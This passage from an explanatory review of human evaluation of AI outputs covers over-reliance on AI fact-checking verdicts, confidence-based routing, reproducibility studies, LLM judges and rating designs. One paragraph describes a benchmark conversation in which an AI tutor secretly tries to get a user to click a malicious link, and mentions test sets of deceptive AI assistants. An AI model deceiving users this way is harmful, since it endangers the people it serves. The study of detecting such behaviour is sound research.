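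The kind of help raters got mattered more than the amount. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. Seeing the system's search results made little difference (68.7%), but raters who also saw selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who saw the system's reasoning, verdict or confidence in addition to this evidence were not reliably more accurate than unassisted raters.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI verdict was right shows what went wrong:

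| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Everything except the confidence score | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the published overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning followed the system whether it was right or wrong. This added about 9 points to overall accuracy when the system was right and took away 6 to 7 when it was wrong, so the two effects mostly cancelled out. Quotations improved accuracy when the verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

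Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse than unassisted raters when the system is wrong. By this definition, the forms of assistance compare as follows:

| Form of assistance | Over-reliance? | Helped when the AI was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No | No |
| Search results and quotations | No | Yes |
| Verdict only | Not clearly | Yes |
| Verdict and confidence | Yes | Yes |
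| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No | No |

"Not clearly" means accuracy fell, but by an amount that could be due to chance. The opposing cases may have failed because raters had too much to read. The researchers also hadn't trained the system to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of whether debate helps raters.

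A sample display in the paper, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, shows why quotations might encourage people to think. One quotation says that adults need 40 mg a day, and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare the two numbers, but one who also sees the system's verdict, "Accurate" and "high (95%)", can skip the comparison. The quotations can also be useful when the system has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because they are copied word for word from web pages.

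Raters relied too much on the AI despite a warning on the display that the information could be misleading and an instruction in the tutorial to be critical. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to people who were at least 80% accurate. The bonus didn't reliably improve overall accuracy, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

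The evidence that quotations are better than no assistance is weaker than the evidence of over-reliance. The p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the same baseline. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in five. When both groups could earn the bonus, quotations still had an advantage (72.4% against 68.9%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

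The best form of help also depends on which sentences people receive. The AI verdict was wrong on about 40% of the 280 sentences, so following it led to many wrong ratings. On sentences where the verdict is right 92% of the time, a display that makes people follow it would probably improve their ratings more than quotations would. But people who merely repeat the verdict add nothing to it, so testing assistance on all the sentences could favor a display that makes human raters redundant.

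### When raters gain experience

The 91.3% that Jain and colleagues report for their best combination comes from a later experiment, in which 264 people saw search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted raters in the first experiment. But people who had taken part before could join again, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

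Practice seems to have mattered a lot. In the next round, the researchers repeated the task with and without assistance, using raters who had by then done more fact-checking. Unassisted single ratings were right 82.7% of the time on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, nearly as often as the 75.1% for the assisted raters behind the 91.3% result.

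| Who labelled the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people on low-confidence sentences, first round | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw quotations, later round | 91.3% |
| AI, with unassisted people, final round | 90.3% |
| AI, with people who saw quotations, final round | 90.5% |

In the final round, the quotations made almost no difference. The full display, with the verdict and confidence, lowered single-rating accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Experienced raters apparently had less to gain from the system's searching, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

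The table doesn't cleanly measure learning, because the rounds had different numbers of ratings per sentence and people who did badly or disliked the work may have been less likely to return. The final round compared assisted and unassisted people at the same time, so it is better evidence of the value of quotations than the comparison between 89.3% and 91.3%. Sending low-confidence sentences to people helped in every round, but the evidence for showing people quotations is mixed.

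### The same approach on other tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether these methods work beyond fact-checking. Their 1,886 questions included reading comprehension, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people from Prolific answered without assistance, and GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The researchers left out one set that was too easy for the model and set aside part of the rest to choose their thresholds, which avoids a weakness of the DeepMind study.

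Routing by confidence barely helped. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the human majority on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The study was far too small to tell whether a gain of 0.4 points was real.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have raised accuracy to just under 78%. The model's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On a test sample of 122 low-confidence questions, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%, whereas DeepMind's raters had done much better than the AI system on its low-confidence sentences. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

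For the low-confidence questions, other participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation:

| Model's main answer | Unassisted people | People who saw two suggestions | Chose a suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% right | 60.9% right | 77.0% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% right | 24.6% right | 61.0% |

People often adopted a suggestion when the model's main answer was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. People were still right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, and some would have chosen the same wrong answer without help. Their overall accuracy on these questions didn't fall, so this isn't over-reliance by the DeepMind definition. But unassisted people were right only 19% of the time, so accuracy may have had little room to fall.

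The comparison with unassisted people is also imperfect. Xu and colleagues let participants use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some people in the unassisted group may have seen a chatbot's answer too.

In another form of help, the model split each question into smaller tasks and asked people about those it was unsure of. This worked fairly well for factual questions that required several look-ups, but it failed on every low-confidence question about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get someone to click a malicious link. The model produced ten tasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

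People and the model did seem to detect different kinds of deception. In that set of 100 conversations, people caught attempts to coax out someone's email address that the model missed, and the model flagged suspicious links that people missed. Routing by the type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence. But the set was small and the researchers found the pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it would need testing on new conversations.

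## Repeating a human evaluation to see whether the result holds

Agreement between two raters is reassuring mainly because it suggests that other people would reach the same result. Repeating the evaluation tests this directly. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues repeated the human evaluation from a study of factual errors in computer-written definitions. Their raters agreed with each other nearly as often as the original raters had, but the large differences between the systems disappeared.

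Researchers can repeat an evaluation more or less completely, and each kind of repetition tests something different:

| What they repeat | What stays the same | Why the result may change |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater labels the same items again | Person, items, instructions | Slips and changes of mind |
| New raters label the same items | Items, instructions | Also differences between people |
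| The whole study, with new raters and new items | Instructions, procedure | Also the choice of items |

### Two new raters for 300 definitions

August, Reinecke and Smith's original 2022 study compared three systems, all now long out of date, for defining scientific terms in simpler or more technical language. Each system wrote two definitions for each of 50 terms, 300 in total. Two raters said whether each definition contained any factual errors and, if so, scored their severity from 1 to 4.

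Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, gave the same 300 definitions to two psychology PhD students. In the original study, at least one author had acted as a rater, which the reproduction project, ReproHum, doesn't allow. The researchers kept the instructions and examples but had to rebuild the rating website because the original platform was no longer available. The students could look things up online. Each took about three hours, or 36 seconds per definition, half the time the researchers had expected.

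| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters found an error | 40% | 54% |
| At least one rater found an error | 60% | 78% |
| Both gave the same yes-or-no label | 80% | 76% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, error or no error | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, severity | 0.55 | 0.13 |

On the yes-or-no question, about half of the fall in alpha comes from the new raters' labels being more lopsided. With evenly split labels, 76% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.52. Agreement on severity collapsed, but the yes-or-no figures gave little warning of what had happened to the comparison between systems:

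| System | Original: both raters found an error | Reproduction: both raters found an error |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

In the original evaluation, DExperts made about four times as many errors as the SVM reranker, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 100 definitions each. In the reproduction, the differences between systems were small enough to be due to chance. When one rater's objection was enough to count a definition as an error, all three systems scored 78%.

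Only one of the three possible comparisons between systems kept its direction in the repeat evaluation, with GeDi still doing better than DExperts. Florescu and colleagues' own figures don't support their statement that the general trends in which models made more errors were "broadly maintained".

The new raters had trouble with incomplete and vague definitions. If they rejected many definitions for being vague, and all three systems were about equally vague, those rejections could have hidden a real difference in how often the systems said something false.

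Florescu and colleagues also had two medical students rate the 174 medical definitions and two physics specialists rate the 42 on physics. Alpha was higher, at 0.68 for medicine and 0.79 for physics, and they conclude that only experts should do this work. The physics figure is fragile because the two specialists disagreed on only one definition, and a second disagreement would have lowered alpha to about 0.65. A more useful analysis would break down the specialists' labels by system to see whether they supported the original ranking. The paper doesn't do this, but its data are public.

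### A measure of reproducibility

To measure how much a score changed, Florescu and colleagues used a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples, called CV*. For n versions of the same study, the published values fit this formula:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here m is the mean of the scores, and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for the small sample. With two scores, s* is the usual sample standard deviation divided by 0.798. The SVM reranker's scores of 16 and 57 have a mean of 36.5 and a sample standard deviation of 28.99, so s* is 36.3 and CV* is 112. With two scores, CV* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean, which here is 41/36.5, or about 112%.

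In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) call CV* values up to about 10 good, those up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. CV* is 43 for GeDi and 21 for DExperts. The average for the three systems is 59, the worst among the six experiments that ReproHum teams repeated that year.

Awkwardly, CV* depends on whether a study counts failures or successes. DExperts' CV* of 21 is medium. If the researchers had instead reported the share of definitions that at least one rater passed, the same labels would have given scores of 33% and 46% and a CV* of 33, which is poor.

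A score can also change without affecting the ranking. In a reproduction of a study on questions and answers for children's stories, the new raters gave all three systems lower readability scores. The average CV* was 26, but the systems stayed in the same order. Someone could therefore rely on the result to choose a system, but not for an absolute score.

Of the six experiments, three kept all their rankings in every reproduction, and the other three had at least one reproduction that contradicted the original. Across 26 experiments repeated since 2023, Belz and colleagues found that those with more raters tended to be more reproducible. Experiments in which raters compared outputs were also more reproducible than those in which they scored outputs one at a time, with an average CV* of 16 against 23. These are loose patterns, since the experiments differed in many other ways. One experiment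 had more than 130 raters in each version but a CV* of 85. Its raters counted contradicted facts, which may have been so rare that a small change in the count was large relative to the mean.

### Language models as a tie-breaker

When a reproduction contradicts the original, the contradiction alone doesn't show which is right. Belz and colleagues therefore gave the definitions to two language models, with nearly the same instructions as the human raters. Both models found an error in 25% of the SVM reranker's definitions, 35% of GeDi's and 85% of DExperts', which ranks the systems in the same order as the original evaluation. Belz and colleagues think the original is more likely to be right, but that the reproduction may have been carried out properly with two unusual raters.

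The idea comes from a companion paper, *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025). It examines three older studies, each with one reproduction that confirmed the original results and one that didn't. Small groups of language models rated the same texts, and their ratings mostly agreed with each other, with the original and with the confirming reproduction. In one case, the other reproduction's scores were unrelated to all the rest, and Huidrom and Belz suspect a coding error that mismatched scores and texts. Such an error would also make the three definition systems look alike, though there is no direct evidence that one occurred.

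The models may agree because they share a bias. They learn from much the same text, and Cohn and colleagues' models agreed with each other far more than with the human labels. Huidrom and Belz don't test for shared bias, and some of the agreement they report comes from overlap between their groups of models. For one study, of meeting summaries, they formed nine groups of four models from a pool of six, so any two groups had at least two models in common.

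The high correlations in that study also depend heavily on one of the seven entries, a human-written summary that nearly everyone put first. The groups' average scores correlated with the original raters' at 0.89 to 0.97, but without that summary, the published averages give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57. The human reproduction that confirmed the original still reaches 0.88 without it. The models' ratings support the suspicion that something went wrong in the other reproduction, whose raters scored the human-written summary below two machine-written ones, but they are much weaker evidence about which machine was best.

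Huidrom and Belz suggest that models may come close to the judgement of the whole population, because they have learned from so much text. That would help on matters of taste, but on matters of fact they could repeat a popular misconception, such as the belief that Fleming won the Nobel Prize alone. For the definitions, the gap between 25% and 85% is large enough to make the original ranking believable. A better way to check the ranking would be to have specialists compare a sample of the definitions with reference works, without knowing which system wrote each one.

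### Raters' consistency with themselves

Suppose two raters agree on 82% of items. They might hold identical opinions but each record the wrong label 10% of the time by accident. If so, each rater would also match only 82% of their own labels when labeling the same items again. If each rater instead matched 98% of their own labels, the two would firmly disagree on some items. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of accidental errors, but firm disagreement calls for clearer instructions or someone who can establish the facts. Researchers need raters to label some items twice to tell which problem they have.

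Human evaluations rarely measure how consistent raters are with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks of AI-written text have no data on this. There is little evidence on medical judgements. Pathologists often contradicted themselves on borderline breast biopsies, and physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study did so on risk disclosure, though they re-rated only six answers.

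Language models are easier to test because their earlier verdicts don't carry over to later runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge whether summaries were consistent with their sources, running each model three times. Alpha between a model's runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. When choosing the better of two conversations, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

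Consistency doesn't make a judge accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier also removed the randomness from the models' output, so that each always gave the same verdict. Qwen3's accuracy against human labels was then 79.2%, compared with an average of 79.4% for its ordinary runs. Taking the majority verdict from three ordinary runs raised accuracy slightly, to 80.6%.

With little extra work, a researcher could measure how consistently each person rates the same item by slipping 50 earlier items into a later session, preferably after enough time for raters to forget them.

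### Six ways of asking

A result may also change because someone asks the question differently. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested this at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Four older models answered a question about why the organisation conducts listening tests, and the researchers picked a good and a bad answer from each. Twenty people judged these eight texts, with five people using each of four methods:

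| Method | Average time | Estimated cost of comparing the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Score each text from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | €169 |
| Say whether each text meets a criterion | 33 minutes | €2,492 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | €2,179 |
| Pick the better of two texts | 61 minutes | €3,673 |

The other two methods were written comments and interviews, which all participants did alongside the main task. The interviews were more informative. For instance, they showed that 45% of participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest".

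GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral 7B came last with all four scoring methods. Llama 2 came second with three of the methods, but third, behind Luminous, when people compared pairs. Popp and colleagues say that the lower ranks varied considerably, and their correlations between methods suggest more variation than these overall rankings do. The study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people, because a different group of five people used each method.

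The choice of texts may have affected the result more than the method did. GPT-4 won because neither of its texts was terrible. The highest-rated single text always came from Llama 2 or Luminous, so a study that used only each model's best answer would have had a different winner.

The cost estimates are also uncertain. Scoring looks about 22 times cheaper than comparing pairs, but each person spent a little under half as long on it. The rest of the difference comes from estimates of how many people each method would need (32 for scoring, 299 for comparing pairs), which the researchers based on these groups of five. They didn't test whether any of the methods would give the same result a second time.

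### More items or more raters per item

Someone who can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 answers rated once or 200 answers rated five times. If the aim is to estimate a system's average score, the uncertainty has two sources. The sample may contain unusually good or bad answers, and individual ratings may be too high or too low. With N items and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the average is:

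Var(mean) = σ²(item) / N + σ²(rater) / (N × K)

σ²(item) is how much the items' true scores vary, and σ²(rater) is how much single ratings vary around an item's true score. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.4:

| | 1,000 items rated once | 200 items rated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from items | 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.0006 | 0.6 / 200 = 0.0030 |
| Variance from ratings | 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.0004 | 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.0004 |
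| Total | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| Standard error | 0.032 | 0.058 |

The second row is the same in both designs because both use 1,000 ratings. Rating items more than once only reduces the number of items rated, so one rating per item gives the most precise average, however noisy the raters are.

The formula ignores that some people are stricter than others on everything they rate. If R people share the work equally, these differences add σ²(strictness) / R to the total. With a strictness variance of 0.05, five raters add 0.01, which is ten times the formula's total for 1,000 single ratings, and 50 raters add 0.001. Recruiting more people can therefore matter much more than how the ratings are divided among items.

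A strict rater distorts a comparison less when they rate every system, because they mark all of them down. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this by drawing many simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. Giving one rater every system's translation of the same document made the rankings much more stable than assigning translations freely. Rankings were also more stable when raters judged each document once than when they judged half as many documents twice. Riley and colleagues warn that results could differ for other tasks and less expert raters.

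More ratings per item make sense if items are expensive. If obtaining an item costs c times as much as rating it, the best number of ratings per item is:

K = √(c × σ²(rater) / σ²(item))

If an item costs ten times as much as a rating, the variances above give a K of about 2.6, so two or three ratings per item would be best.

Using more raters per item is also better when researchers want to know how opinion divides on each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other, using the patterns of disagreement in real datasets. In a dataset about offensive language, detecting the difference by majority vote took 2,500 ratings, with two per item, while comparing the full spread of labels took 1,000, with 140 per item.

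That second design allows only about seven items, too few to be a fair sample of what a model can do. It works in the simulation because the worse model has the same proportion of noise in every item, whereas a real model may fail on a few particular questions. The researchers didn't test their results on newly collected ratings. A later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), recommends more items for checking a model against the majority vote, and often more than ten raters per item for capturing the range of opinion.

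A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), complicates the advice about majority votes. It resampled real ratings while keeping track of who had given them. For comments that raters had labelled in batches, detecting a difference in majority-vote accuracy took 2,500 ratings, compared with 500 when the simulation left out each rater's habits. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, detecting a difference took 5,000 ratings even with majority-vote accuracy, and worked best with 40 raters per conversation.

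These datasets cover offensiveness and safety. On factual questions the spread of opinion matters less, but extra raters can still help find errors. If raters miss four errors in five, as Cecil and Freedman's first raters did, a system with errors in 10% of its answers will appear to have them in 2%, whether the study collects one rating for each of 1,000 answers or averages five ratings for each of 200. Using five raters per answer would give a more accurate estimate only if someone investigated every error that any of them reported.

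A study that rates each item only once also can't measure how far its raters agree. To measure agreement with the same 1,000 ratings, a study can rate 800 items once and another 40, chosen at random, five times. With the variances in the table, this raises the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.034.
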